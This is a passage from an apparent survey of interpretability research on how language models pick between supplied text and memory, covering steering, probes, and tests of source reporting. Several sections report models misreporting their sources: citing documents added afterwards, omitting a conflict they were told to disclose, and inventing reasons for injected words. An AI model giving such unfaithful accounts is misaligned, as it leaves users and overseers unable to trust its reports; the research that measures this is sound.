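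## Experiments on the internal states that select a source

The training by Minder and colleagues mostly made Llama-3.1-8B use an ability it already had, so some part of the network must affect whether an answer comes from the supplied text or from memory. Researchers have looked for that part by editing a model's internal numbers while it runs and checking whether its answers switch from one source to the other.

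### Editing a model while it runs

A language model processes each token in a series of layers (Llama-3.1-8B has 32). For every token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called the *residual stream*. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its results to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so in the later layers the list at the prompt's last token reflects the whole prompt. The model computes the next token from that list.

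In *activation patching*, an experimenter runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some internal numbers from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose two prompts contain the same false sentence about London but opposite instructions. If copying one layer's output from the first run into the second changes the answer from "London" to "Paris", that layer carries information that affects the choice.

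Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original list of numbers, v is a vector of the same length, α is a number that sets how strongly v changes h, and h' is the edited list. Experimenters usually get v by averaging the internal states for each of two groups of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. For example, if h is (5, 2) and v is (1, −3), then h' is (7, −4) when α = 2 and (4, 5) when α = −1. A negative α pushes the model in the opposite direction.

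The experimenter can set the steering strength α to any value, so steering can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. If the answer changes, the edit can control the choice of source, but the unedited model may make that choice in another way. Patching in values from real prompts is better evidence about the unedited model, because the model produces those values without any edit.

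### A single direction for text or memory

Minder and colleagues first used patching to find the layers involved. Copying only the attention output at the last token from a prompt with the opposite instruction, in layers 12 to 16, was enough to switch the fine-tuned Llama's answer in both directions. But when they read out the most likely answer at each layer, the text's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and the later layers seem to retrieve the matching answer. The text's answer and the recalled answer also entered at partly different layers, which suggests that the model copies and recalls by different mechanisms.

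They then looked for a single direction in the residual stream that encodes the choice of source. They learned it at layer 16 without changing the model's weights.

1. Take two prompts with the same false text and the same question but opposite instructions.
2. Split the internal state of each into the part that lies along a candidate direction and the remainder.
3. Replace the first part in one prompt with the corresponding part from the other, and keep the remainder.
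4. Adjust the direction until this swap makes the model give the other prompt's answer as often as possible.

A single number describes how far a state lies along the direction. To use the direction as a control, the researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set this number by hand in one layer, to 6 for the text and −6 for memory. At 6, the model should follow the text and say that the capital of France is London, and at −6 it should say Paris. The fine-tuned model's pair accuracy across the two settings was 83%, compared with 95% with the written instructions and no edit.

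The same direction also worked in versions of Llama that had not been trained on the task. The ordinary chat version reached a pair accuracy of 73%, well above its result with written instructions. The base version scored 0% when given only the text and question, but with ten solved examples in the prompt it did better than with written instructions, and better than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction did little in a base model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. They suggest that its weights differed most from those of the model in which they had learned the direction.

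These results make it unlikely that the fine-tuning created the direction. They also suggest why a model might not follow an instruction to use its memory. Across versions of the model, Minder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.908 between pair accuracy and the distance between the average values under the two instructions. Since the chat version did better when they set the value by hand, the written instructions may often have failed because they didn't move this value far enough. A correlation across a handful of versions is weak evidence alone, but it fits the steering result.

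They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. In Llama, steering also matched or beat the written instructions on questions that need an extra step of reasoning and on arithmetic, although the instructions had worked badly there. Like the fine-tuning, steering worked better when the model could copy the answer straight from the text.

### Copying takes a weaker push than recall

A plausible supplied text makes it hard for a model to answer from memory when told to. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found a related asymmetry in two small models, Gemma2-2B and T5Gemma-2B. A weak intervention on the models' internal states made them copy a name from the prompt, but restoring recall took a much stronger one.

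They built their vector from sentences that mention a wrong answer in one of two ways. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one sentence places it in the Americas "according to records", while another mentions the Americas only as a popular source of heirloom seeds. The first kind of sentence usually leads a model to copy the wrong answer, and the second usually lets it recall the right one. They subtracted the average internal state for the first kind from the average for the second, over 27 types of fact, to get a vector that points towards recall.

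Subtracting this vector in the middle layers at a strength of 3 induced copying with little loss of fluency. It worked whether the researchers edited the tokens of the planted name, those of the question's subject or the last token of the prompt. Restoring recall required a strength of 30 in the early layers and worked only when they edited the tokens of the planted name. That edit also damaged the models' fluency, as shown by a sharp rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is. At a strength of 100, the output broke down whether the edit was meant to induce copying or recall.

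Attention measurements showed that after an edit to the planted name, the later layers attended less to that name and more to the subject of the question. The remembered answer then overtook the planted one. An edit at the last token probably came too late, because the model had already taken up the planted name.

Copying took weaker edits than recall and worked from more places, but it did not succeed more often. On one set of questions, the best edits raised recall from near zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B and 74% in T5Gemma-2B. They raised copying, also from near zero, to only 34% and 46%. The copying prompts mentioned the planted name in a sentence that didn't answer the question, such as a note that official logs include an entry under that name, so a model that copied the name was not grounding its answer in the text.

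The tenfold difference in strength is a rough estimate. Farahani and colleagues tested strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100, so recall might have returned at some value between 3 and 30. They also used only 50 questions from each of two collections. They instructed the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use internal knowledge otherwise, so a push towards recall had to overcome both that instruction and the text. The asymmetry may be real, but this experiment cannot show how much of it comes from the prompt.

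### One direction tried on many tasks

Lou and colleagues used a simpler method. They ran the model twice on each question, once with the question alone and once with a false passage before it. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in five different wordings without the passage, and with the false name when the passage was present. The vector was the difference between the average last-token states from the two kinds of run. They chose the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, which was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B.

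Adding the vector steers the model towards its memory, and subtracting it steers towards the passage. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each source before and after steering towards it on NQ-Swap, the set of search questions with swapped names.

| Model | Memory, before | Memory, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 55.5 |
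| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 60.2 |

Three of the four models moved further towards memory than towards the passage, while Qwen moved further towards the passage. The researchers tuned the strength of the push separately for each direction, so these figures do not contradict the finding that recall needs a stronger push. They show that larger models can recover a good deal of recall when the strength is chosen carefully.

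Steering still gave only partial control. On one question, Llama continued to place Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, as the passage did, at every steering strength up to 3. Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict to resolve. On questions from four other sets that Llama had answered perfectly without a passage, its accuracy fell to between 81% and 98%, depending on the set and the direction of steering.

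Lou and colleagues' main claim is about transfer, so they applied each model's vector from NQ-Swap, without refitting, to other sets of factual conflicts. In Llama, it raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. They then tried it on seven harder tests of three kinds: answering from retrieved documents, answering from long conversation histories, and following explicit rules about output format.

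Every score rose in all four models, but by very different amounts. The largest consistent gains came on RGB, a test that supplies false documents and counts the documents' answer as correct. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82% and Gemma's from 71% to 88%. On the other six tests, 22 of the 24 gains were below five points. The other two were on a test of conversation histories, where Qwen improved from 28.2% to 45.4% and Gemma from 9.2% to 17.2%. The large gains on RGB don't show transfer to other kinds of task, because RGB tests factual conflict. The evidence for such transfer is consistent but mostly modest.

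Lou and colleagues define a positive α as a push towards memory, but in their examples from RGB, a positive α changes the model's answer to the document's false one, for instance from Joe Biden to Donald Trump as the winner of the 2020 presidential election. This reversal makes the direction harder to interpret, and they do not explain it. It could be a labelling error, or the vector could act differently on these longer prompts.

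The recipe is also ambiguous because only one of the two groups of prompts contains a passage, so the vector might mark the presence of a text instead of a decision to follow it. To check this, the researchers built vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant passages. These vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, with *cosine similarities* of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions, and had much of the same effect. On the set with the largest gain, the original vector raised the share of remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5% in this comparison, while the vector from agreeing passages raised it to 72.6% and the one from irrelevant passages to 74.0%.

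Conflict between the sources therefore contributes to the vector's effect, but much of the effect seems to come from making the model behave as though a passage were absent or present. That would explain why the vector works across so many tasks, since all of them put relevant text in the prompt.

### Exchanging natural values instead of adding a vector

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, asked whether an unedited model uses such a direction. They studied how the stated authority of a false claim affects whether a model adopts it. One prompt states that the grass is "definitely purple", while its partner mentions an unverified rumour that the grass is purple. Both prompts contain the same claim and question, and the model picks one of 12 colours.

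Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim about 90% of the time when the prompt stated it with high authority, but only 14% of the time when the prompt stated it with low authority. The earlier experiments with planted sentences had mostly left out such cues of authority. However, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's behaviour by only about one percentage point.

Shih and colleagues looked for an authority direction using only prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply encode which of two competing answers the model preferred. They subtracted the average internal state for low-authority prompts from the average for high-authority ones. Adding the resulting direction at one layer, at four times its natural size, raised the rate at which Qwen followed low-authority false claims from 14% to 76%. By the usual standard, this would be enough to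 conclude that the direction controls whether the model follows a claim.

In a stricter test without such enlargement, they took a high-authority and a low-authority version of the same false claim and exchanged only the states' values along the authority direction. They repeated this at eight layers. If the model uses this direction, a "definite" claim should then have less influence and a rumour more. The exchange closed 68% of the gap between the two versions in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Exchanging values along random directions closed almost none of it.

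These percentages add the effects of the two swaps, so a complete exchange of the two versions' effects would score 200%. At 100%, the model would follow both versions equally often. Qwen's 68% therefore means each swap moved the model, on average, about a third of the way to a complete exchange. The direction accounts for part of the effect of authority, but most of the effect arises in other ways. The evidence is weaker for Llama and OLMo, where some carefully matched control directions had nearly as large an effect.

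### Why a good direction on one task can fail on another

Shih and colleagues then built a second task about what objects are made of, with no answers in common with the colour task. Qwen followed high-authority false claims 58% of the time and low-authority ones 2%, a gap of 56 points. Exchanging values along a direction learned on materials closed 57% of this gap, while exchanging them along the direction learned on colours closed only 9%. Similarly, on the colour task, the colour direction closed 74% of the gap and the material direction 21%.

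The values transferred much better. When the researchers kept the material direction but inserted values measured on colour prompts, they closed 68% of the gap on the material task. Average values for high and low authority worked about as well as values from individual prompts. Both tasks seem to use a similar scale from low to high authority, but the scale lies along a different direction in each.

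A further experiment, with facts about states and countries, shows that a model's internal state can contain information that has little influence on its answer. A direction learned on one group of facts distinguished high-authority from low-authority prompts in the other group almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it at any single layer barely changed the answers. The largest effects were 0.014 and 0.038, compared with 0.454 and 0.492 for the wording itself. Adding some redundant sentences to the prompt also greatly reduced the influence of authority on the answers, while the authority signal remained easy to read.

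This last result is less decisive than it looks, because Shih and colleagues edited one layer at a time here but eight layers in the colour task. They acknowledge that repeated edits might have had a larger effect on states and countries.

Their study and that of Lou and colleagues, who reported a direction that works across many tasks, differ enough in design for both to be right, despite the apparent conflict in their findings.

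| | Lou and colleagues | Shih and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to find the direction | A question with and without a false passage | The same true claim with high and low stated authority |
| What the direction may mark | Presence or influence of supplied text | Authority of one claim |
| Edit | Add a vector at a tuned strength | Exchange values between real prompts |
| Layers edited | One | Eight in the main tests |
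| Transfer tested on | Other conflicts, retrieval, conversation histories, rules | Colours and materials, states and countries |

The type of edit alone could produce much of the disagreement. Suppose a task's own direction and an imported one have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the natural difference between two prompts lies entirely along the task's own direction. An exchange along the imported direction moves the state by half of that difference, and only half of this movement lies along the task's own direction, so a quarter of the effect remains. Doubling the strength of an added vector can make up for the mismatch. A tuned vector can therefore succeed on a new task even if the unedited model relies on a somewhat different direction for that task.

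The two directions also concern different things, the presence of a text and the authority of a claim. Every retrieval task involves a text, while a claim's authority may be more closely tied to its subject. Neither direction is quite a task mode. For example, a confidently worded claim gives a model some reason to believe the text, but it doesn't indicate whether the user wants the text's answer.

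The direction that Minder and colleagues found is closer to a mode, because they learned it from explicit instructions about which source to use. They learned it by swapping values that the model had produced itself, which makes it more likely that the model uses this direction. But they selected the direction for its power to change the answer, and they set its value by hand when they tested it on other kinds of question. Swapping the model's own values between runs with opposite instructions on a new task would show whether the unedited model uses the same direction there.

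A vector that works is useful to a developer who only wants control, even if the model normally chooses its source in another way. The stricter test matters for the claim that a model is aware of its mode. It also matters for attempts to identify the source of an answer from the model's internal state, since a readable signal may not have influenced the answer.

### Sparse features and attention heads

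A single direction may combine several signals. To separate them, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the internal state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry, called a *feature*, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. An experimenter can then steer the model by adding the vectors for particular features.

An earlier method, SpARE, selects many features whose activity correlates with following the text or following memory. In the comparison by Lou and colleagues, it performed about as well on Llama as their single direction. SpARE raised remembered answers to 58.7% and passage answers to 52.7%, while the single direction raised them to 56.8% and 55.5%.

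Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that most of the features selected in this way contribute little. In some layers, one well-chosen feature worked better than all of them together. So they turned up one feature at a time and recorded which others became more active. Features activated by many others were likely to be important. They kept the best of these in the most effective layer and the layers before it, which left eight features in Gemma-2-9B.

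They tested the method on questions for which the model had ignored an altered document, and counted a switch to the document's answer as a success. With the method, Gemma switched to the document's answer on 79.3% of the NQ-Swap questions, compared with 69.5% with SpARE and 11.5% with context-aware decoding. Across three models and two sets of questions, the method's accuracy was 18% higher than SpARE's in relative terms, but more than half of this improvement came from Gemma's result on one set. On NQ-Swap questions that Gemma already answered from the document, it kept 99.2% of its correct answers with the method's smaller edit, compared with 76.8% with SpARE.

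The selected features made later layers attend more to the answer in the document. This result agrees with the attention measurements of Farahani and colleagues and with the layers that Minder and colleagues found by patching attention outputs. All three results suggest that following a text depends heavily on whether attention carries the text's answer forward. But Zhang and colleagues steered only towards the document, so their experiment doesn't show that the same features can restore recall.

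Other researchers have edited attention directly. Each layer contains many *attention heads*, which gather different information from earlier tokens in parallel. Minder et al. report that Yu et al. and Ortu et al. found heads that promote either the text's answer or the remembered one, but that editing these heads gave only limited control in both directions. Jin et al. traced how individual heads affected the answer and switched off a selected group, which controlled the choice more effectively.

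Methods that edit attention heads seem to transfer less well to other tasks than methods that use directions. Lou and colleagues ran JUICE, a newer method that also edits attention, on their seven harder tests. The only gain on Llama or Qwen was 1.5 points, for Llama on one test of conversation histories. JUICE had raised Llama's rate of remembered answers on NQ-Swap from 33.7% to 53.4%, so a method that works well on short factual conflicts can fail on longer tasks.

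### Recitation, invention and longer answers

These experiments mostly contrast a supplied text with memory, usually memory of a fact. The proverb test MemoTrap gives limited evidence about recitation. Lou and colleagues applied their vector, derived from factual conflicts, to this test. Pushing towards the prompt raised the share of endings that followed the instruction from 30.0% to 53.3% in Llama, but only from 5.3% to 13.4% in Qwen and from 16.2% to 20.2% in Gemma. Pushing Llama towards memory raised the share of familiar endings from 66.7% to 75.4%.

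A direction learned from facts therefore also influences memorised wording, at least in Llama. If anything, this suggests that the direction groups recall and recitation together as "memory" and could not be used to choose between them. The test covers only the last word of a familiar phrase, so it is weak evidence about reciting a page of Hugo. A better experiment would ask for the same memorised passage twice, once word for word and once in paraphrase, and swap internal values between the two prompts. Both requests draw on training, so any direction that switched the output would have to represent how exact the wording must be rather than its source.

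Finding a state that makes a model invent would need a similar comparison, such as between requests for a true account of an event and requests for an invented one. The work on factuality signals during stories and role-play does not identify such a state, because it tracks how a model represents particular claims.

The main experiments were also limited to open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, although Lou and colleagues saw the same general trend in four larger ones. Outsiders cannot run these edits on commercial systems, because the edits require access to the model's internal state. The answers were also short, usually a name, a date or a colour. A single edit at the end of the prompt cannot specify when to switch sources within a long summary or essay.

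## Tests of whether models can report the source of an answer

A researcher can edit a model's internal state to change which source it uses, but most users can only ask the model whether its answer came from the document, from memory or from a guess. The model can misreport the source of a correct answer. Suppose a document gives Paris as the capital of France and the model writes "Paris, according to the document". If the model produced "Paris" from what it learned in training and then added the phrase, its report of the source is wrong, even though the document supports the answer.

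### Checking a report by changing the document

Nobody can detect this error by reading the output, so an experimenter has to change the input. *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a 2026 formula for the effect of removing a document:

score = p(claim | document present) − p(claim | document removed)

Suppose the model names the director of an obscure film with probability 0.97 when it has the document and 0.02 when it does not. The score is 0.95, so the answer depended on the document. For the answer "Paris", the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.96. The score of 0.03 shows that the model did not need the document, but it could still have copied the answer from it. The experimenter should also replace "Paris" with "London" in the document and see whether the answer changes. But the altered document creates a conflict that the original did not, so the model may handle it differently.

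To distinguish memory from a guess, the experimenter can remove the document and check whether the answer survives rewording, as *Task Matters* did.

The last step is to compare these results with the model's claim, using enough answers from each source. If 95% of a search system's answers come from documents, a model that always reports "from the document" will be right 95% of the time without any information about its own processing.

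### Reading the source from internal states

Before asking whether models can report an answer's source, researchers have checked whether the models' internal states contain that information. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du et al., 2024) gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. A probe on the model's internal state at the prompt's last token distinguished the two cases with about 90% accuracy. The probe performed at chance in the early layers and best around layer 14.

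Another probe predicted which source the model's answer would match when the passage contradicted the model's memory. Its predictions improved up to layer 16, so Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects a conflict before it selects a source. At the same layer in a closely related model, Minder and colleagues found a direction that could switch the source.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, tested whether such a probe works on new kinds of fact. They gave four models statements that contradicted what the models had learned, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", then trained probes on some kinds of relation and tested them on others. The probes were up to 87% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Probes on the prompt's first token stayed at chance, as expected, because that token comes before the false claim.

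A probe at the false name could already partly predict the source of the answer, before the model had read the question. The probe must therefore be detecting something about the claim that makes the model likely to accept or reject it later, rather than a record of how the model answered.

### Probes trained without conflicts

Another drawback of training on conflicts is that a probe may learn to recognise a disagreement instead of a source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoided this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* by building examples in which only one source could supply the answer.

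1. Take a name from a Wikipedia passage and test, with three prompts, whether the model can produce it without the passage.
2. If it can, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If it cannot, leave the name in and delete a different one, so that the model has to read it.
4. Ask for the name and record the internal state as the model answers.

On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a linear probe that combined all layers had a macro-F1 score between 0.91 and 0.96. Macro-F1 gives recalled and copied answers equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the passage's wording partly predicted the source of an answer, but much less accurately than the probe did.

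In a harder test, the researchers paired known facts with irrelevant passages. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers as recalled, so it was not simply detecting the presence of a text. When an unrelated passage contained the answer, accuracy fell to 72%. On the conflicts that Tighidet and colleagues used, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, better than the earlier probes but well below its score on its own data.

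When both the passage and memory could supply the answer, the probe labelled 87% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the passage in such cases. This may be true, but they had no independent way to establish the source of each answer, so they could not check whether the probe's labels were correct.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied the same difficult case, in which text and memory agree. They compared nine models' internal states with and without a Wikipedia passage to try to tell whether the passage was old enough to have been in the training data. Their score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing. Methods that used only the probabilities of the text scored 0.55 to 0.60, while comparing internal states scored 0.71 to 0.95.

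If a passage in the prompt also appeared in a model's training data, the model may recall its contents or read them from the prompt. Yu and colleagues therefore do not claim that their method identifies the source of any single answer.

### Recall, shortcuts and guesses

"From memory" also covers several different processes. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built a method called PRISM to separate such cases. It produces examples of four kinds:

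- **Generic text:** the model continues a sentence without supplying a fact.
- **Guesswork:** it gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but the answer does not persist across rewordings.
- **Heuristics:** it gives a stable answer based on a surface clue. The researchers used invented people, about whom the model could not have learned anything.
- **Exact recall:** it gives a stable and correct answer about a well-known subject, with no such clue in the prompt.

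An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings. The researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model had memorised a fact.

The PRISM study also examined 1,209 correct answers that earlier work had treated as recall. The model probably used a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that it probably had not memorised the fact. Recall depended more on the middle layers, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late ones, so the categories seem to reflect real differences in processing. But PRISM selects clear examples and does not sort every answer, so it could supply questions for testing a model's reports but could not check all of them.

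*KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how answers vary over repeated attempts. It asks each question in 20 wordings, collects 100 answers and uses statistical tests to assign one of five statuses. The table gives invented counts for a question with three options, of which A is correct.

| Status | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Conflicting correct | 46 | 44 | 10 |
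| Absent | 36 | 33 | 31 |
| Conflicting wrong | 10 | 46 | 44 |
| Consistent wrong | 8 | 80 | 12 |

The tests first check whether most replies are invalid, such as refusals, and then whether the valid ones are spread about evenly across the options. Either result means that the model lacks the knowledge. Otherwise, the tests discard unlikely options and check whether one of the remaining options clearly leads. An overall measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, would miss some of these distinctions. Shares of 45%, 45% and 10% have almost the same entropy as 60%, 20% and 20%, although only the second set has a clear favourite.

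For nine models and four sets of questions, supplying a supporting text raised the share of questions the models answered consistently and correctly. It sometimes also raised the share on which they showed no knowledge of the answer, as with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical research questions.

These statuses can be used to check a model's claim that it is guessing. But KScope cannot distinguish recall from a shortcut, because a model that always infers nationality from a surname also answers consistently.

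### Picking a document without saying so

*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) tested what a model discloses when two supplied documents contradict each other. In one example, the documents date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989. The prompt told the model to describe any disagreement, but the model answered only that the game came out in 1989. Across 1,500 such prompts, Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of responses.

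The model's internal state almost perfectly indicated which document it had followed, with an AUC of 0.994. When the researchers swapped the documents, the signal tracked the chosen document rather than its position. Steering the model one way along the direction of this signal raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 32.2%.

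The near-perfect reading is of limited use because the signal was clearest while the model was writing its answer, when anyone could identify the chosen document by searching the two texts for "1989". The user still needs a warning that the other document disagrees, and the signal for whether the model would give one was separate and weaker. That signal was strongest in a later layer, just before the response began, and distinguished responses that mentioned the conflict from one-sided ones with an AUC of 0.77.

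The researchers then steered the model on 109 prompts where it had failed to mention the conflict and had not known either answer beforehand. When they combined two steering directions, the model acknowledged the conflict in 46 cases, but 56 answers remained one-sided. To be useful, the model would also have to avoid warning of a conflict when documents agree, or users would learn to ignore its warnings. The full disclosure experiment used only this model, and another language model judged the responses.

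### Citations attached afterwards

Models most often report a source by citing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also influenced the model in producing it. The paper uses the term *post-rationalisation* for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite.

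In one test of whether models can report the source of an answer, researchers took a few words from a model's cited answer, added them to another document and asked the question again. Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to cite documents, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, and in 57% when the model had first judged it relevant but not cited it.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's answer was that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

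This happened for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% on one based on web pages. They also measured what the model cited without the added words, which showed that one result could mislead. When the altered passage was one that the original answer already cited for something else, the model cited it somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. This high rate was not evidence of post-rationalisation, because these passages were chosen from those the model had already cited in its original answers.

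Both papers overstate their results when they treat these rates as shares of unfaithful citations. The test measures how often planted words attract a citation. A model could keep its original citation despite the planted words and still have added it after producing the answer, and a citation that moves does not prove that the answer came from memory. Removing the cited article and checking whether the model still names Ledger would test more directly whether it answered from memory. The results do show that a citation can depend on matching words even when a better source is available.

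Rewarding correct answers did not measurably reduce how often models followed planted words. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. On search questions, the agents followed the planted words for 12.8% to 14.7% of statements, compared with 14.0% for the original model. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

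### Whether a model recognises its own output as intended

A model might produce citations and explanations entirely from the visible text, for example by seeing an answer, finding a matching document and naming it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) suggests that some self-reports also use earlier internal states. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in a Claude model's turn as though the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had added a vector for "bread" to the model's earlier internal state, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it.

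The visible text was the same in both cases, so the internal state must have affected the report. But this ability was unreliable. In a related test, Lindsey inserted concepts into Claude Opus 4.1's internal state, and the model detected and correctly named them only about 20% of the time.

A model could also recognise an output as intended without being able to identify its source. A model that copies "London" from a document and one that recalls "Paris" could both correctly report that they intended their answers.

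### From a readable signal to a dependable report

Instead of relying on the model's own account, a developer could show a probe's reading next to each answer. But if few answers come from memory, even an accurate probe could give mostly false warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers come from memory and a probe is right 92% of the time for both sources. It would correctly flag 46 of the 50, but also wrongly flag 76 of the 950 answers that came from documents. Brink and colleagues also note that each model needs its own probe, and that their method works less well on answers that do not centre on a name.

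The alternative is to train the model to report its source. Asking for more explanation may not achieve this, since GPT-4o's written reasoning could omit that its summary would change a document's claim. Khan and Bhuyan propose including faithful citation in the reward. If a probe supplied that reward, the model might learn to produce internal states that score well on the probe without changing how it answers. Removing documents would give a more trustworthy score because it tests behaviour, but testing each passage separately for an answer based on five passages would take at least five more runs.

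Even this score would not show whether an answer came from the document or from memory when the two agree. A developer could instead train the model to make a checkable claim, such as "The document says Paris, and I would have given the same answer without it." The developer could then check the first half by reading the document and the second half by running the model without it.

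## What deployed systems do instead of an explicit mode

A product could let users choose the task mode with a switch, so that the model wouldn't have to infer it. As of late 2026, no major chat product appears to offer a switch for recall, grounding or invention. Existing settings control *reasoning effort*, which is how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and whether it can search the web. Turning on search gives the model access to web pages but doesn't tell it what to do when a page contradicts its memory. Extra reasoning doesn't settle this either. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning usually widened the gap between how faithfully models summarised agreeable and disagreeable documents.

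### Bing Chat's three styles

Microsoft came closest to a mode switch in 2023 with Bing Chat, a chatbot that could search the web. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on 28 February that his team had tested several versions of a three-way selector and chosen one. The selector, which offered Creative, Balanced and Precise, seemed to be live the next day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing AI Chat Response Tones Precise Balanced Creative* (2023).

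Parakhin's later explanation of when to use each style, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes*, differs from the description of the styles in Microsoft's announcement.

| Style | Microsoft's announcement | Parakhin's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Creative | Longer and more descriptive | For new content; longer, more expressive and slower |
| Balanced | Somewhere in between | For common tasks such as search; fastest |
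| Precise | Shorter and more focused on search | Most factual, with the least conjecture |

The selector therefore combined length, speed, use of search and willingness to speculate in one choice. A user who wanted a short poem or a long factual report had no obvious setting. Precise was the nearest to a grounded mode, but its description combined the source of an answer ("focused on search") with its truth ("most factual"), and an answer that relied on a wrong search result would fit only the first. Creative did not clearly permit made-up facts, because a long and expressive account of a real event can still be accurate. Users could not choose a style for recall without search, or for recitation.

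It is also unclear from these descriptions what kind of mode signal the selector was. It could have changed the instructions, the decoding settings or the model itself.

Microsoft later renamed the product Copilot, and at least some users lost the choice of style. In May 2024 an anonymous user asked on Microsoft's support forum where the other two styles had gone (*Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"?*). The reply came from another user, not a Microsoft employee, and one forum post can't establish when or why the company withdrew the styles for everyone.

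Similar labels are still in use. CometAI, the University of Texas at Dallas' chat platform, has sliders for temperature and response length. According to UT Dallas' *How to Tune Conversation Parameters*, these let users make the output "more creative or precise". The separate length slider improves on Bing's selector, because users can ask for a short reply without also asking for a cautious one. But temperature is not a mode signal, so sliding it towards "precise" does not tell the model to keep to a document.

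### Instructions, retrieval and citations

Most products set the mode indirectly, through what they put in the prompt and how they present the answer. The table shows what each method changes and what it leaves to the model.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instruction | The standard named in the prompt | Whether to obey when text and memory conflict |
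| Retrieval | The text in the context | Whether to use that text |
| Uploaded sources only | Where the program can search | Whether to add what it learned in training |
| Citations | What the reader can easily check | Whether the cited text actually produced the answer |

Developers usually put their instructions in a *system prompt*, text that the program places before the user's messages. These instructions can be very strict about keeping to a supplied text. Vectara, which sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, publishes the prompt it uses to test how well models summarise. The prompt limits the summary to information in the passage and forbids inference and the use of internal knowledge. It also caps the summary at 20% of the original length, requires the same tone as the passage, and provides a fixed sentence for declining when the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant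 or insufficient.

Some of these rules go beyond grounding. If a passage states that a shop opens only from Monday to Friday, a summary stating that it closes at weekends is well grounded but relies on a small inference. The prompt also asks for only the summary, so a model given dangerous health advice to summarise cannot add an explicit disclaimer. That rule could make summaries less faithful, as happened with Gemma-3 12B when Zahraei and colleagues gave it a strict instruction that ruled out disclaimers.

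A system prompt also applies to every request, including those that need a different mode. A company might instruct its support assistant to answer only from the product manuals. When a customer asks for a funny birthday message about a broken dishwasher, the assistant has to refuse or break the instruction. The customer has clearly asked for invention, but can't see the earlier instruction that conflicts with the request.

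Retrieval systems set the mode through what they put in the prompt. A typical system splits documents into passages, searches for those most relevant to the user's question, and adds them to the prompt, often with an instruction to base the answer on them. The model then writes its reply as usual. Much of the effect probably comes from the model's existing tendency to follow supplied text, which Jeripity Venkata observed even without an instruction to use it.

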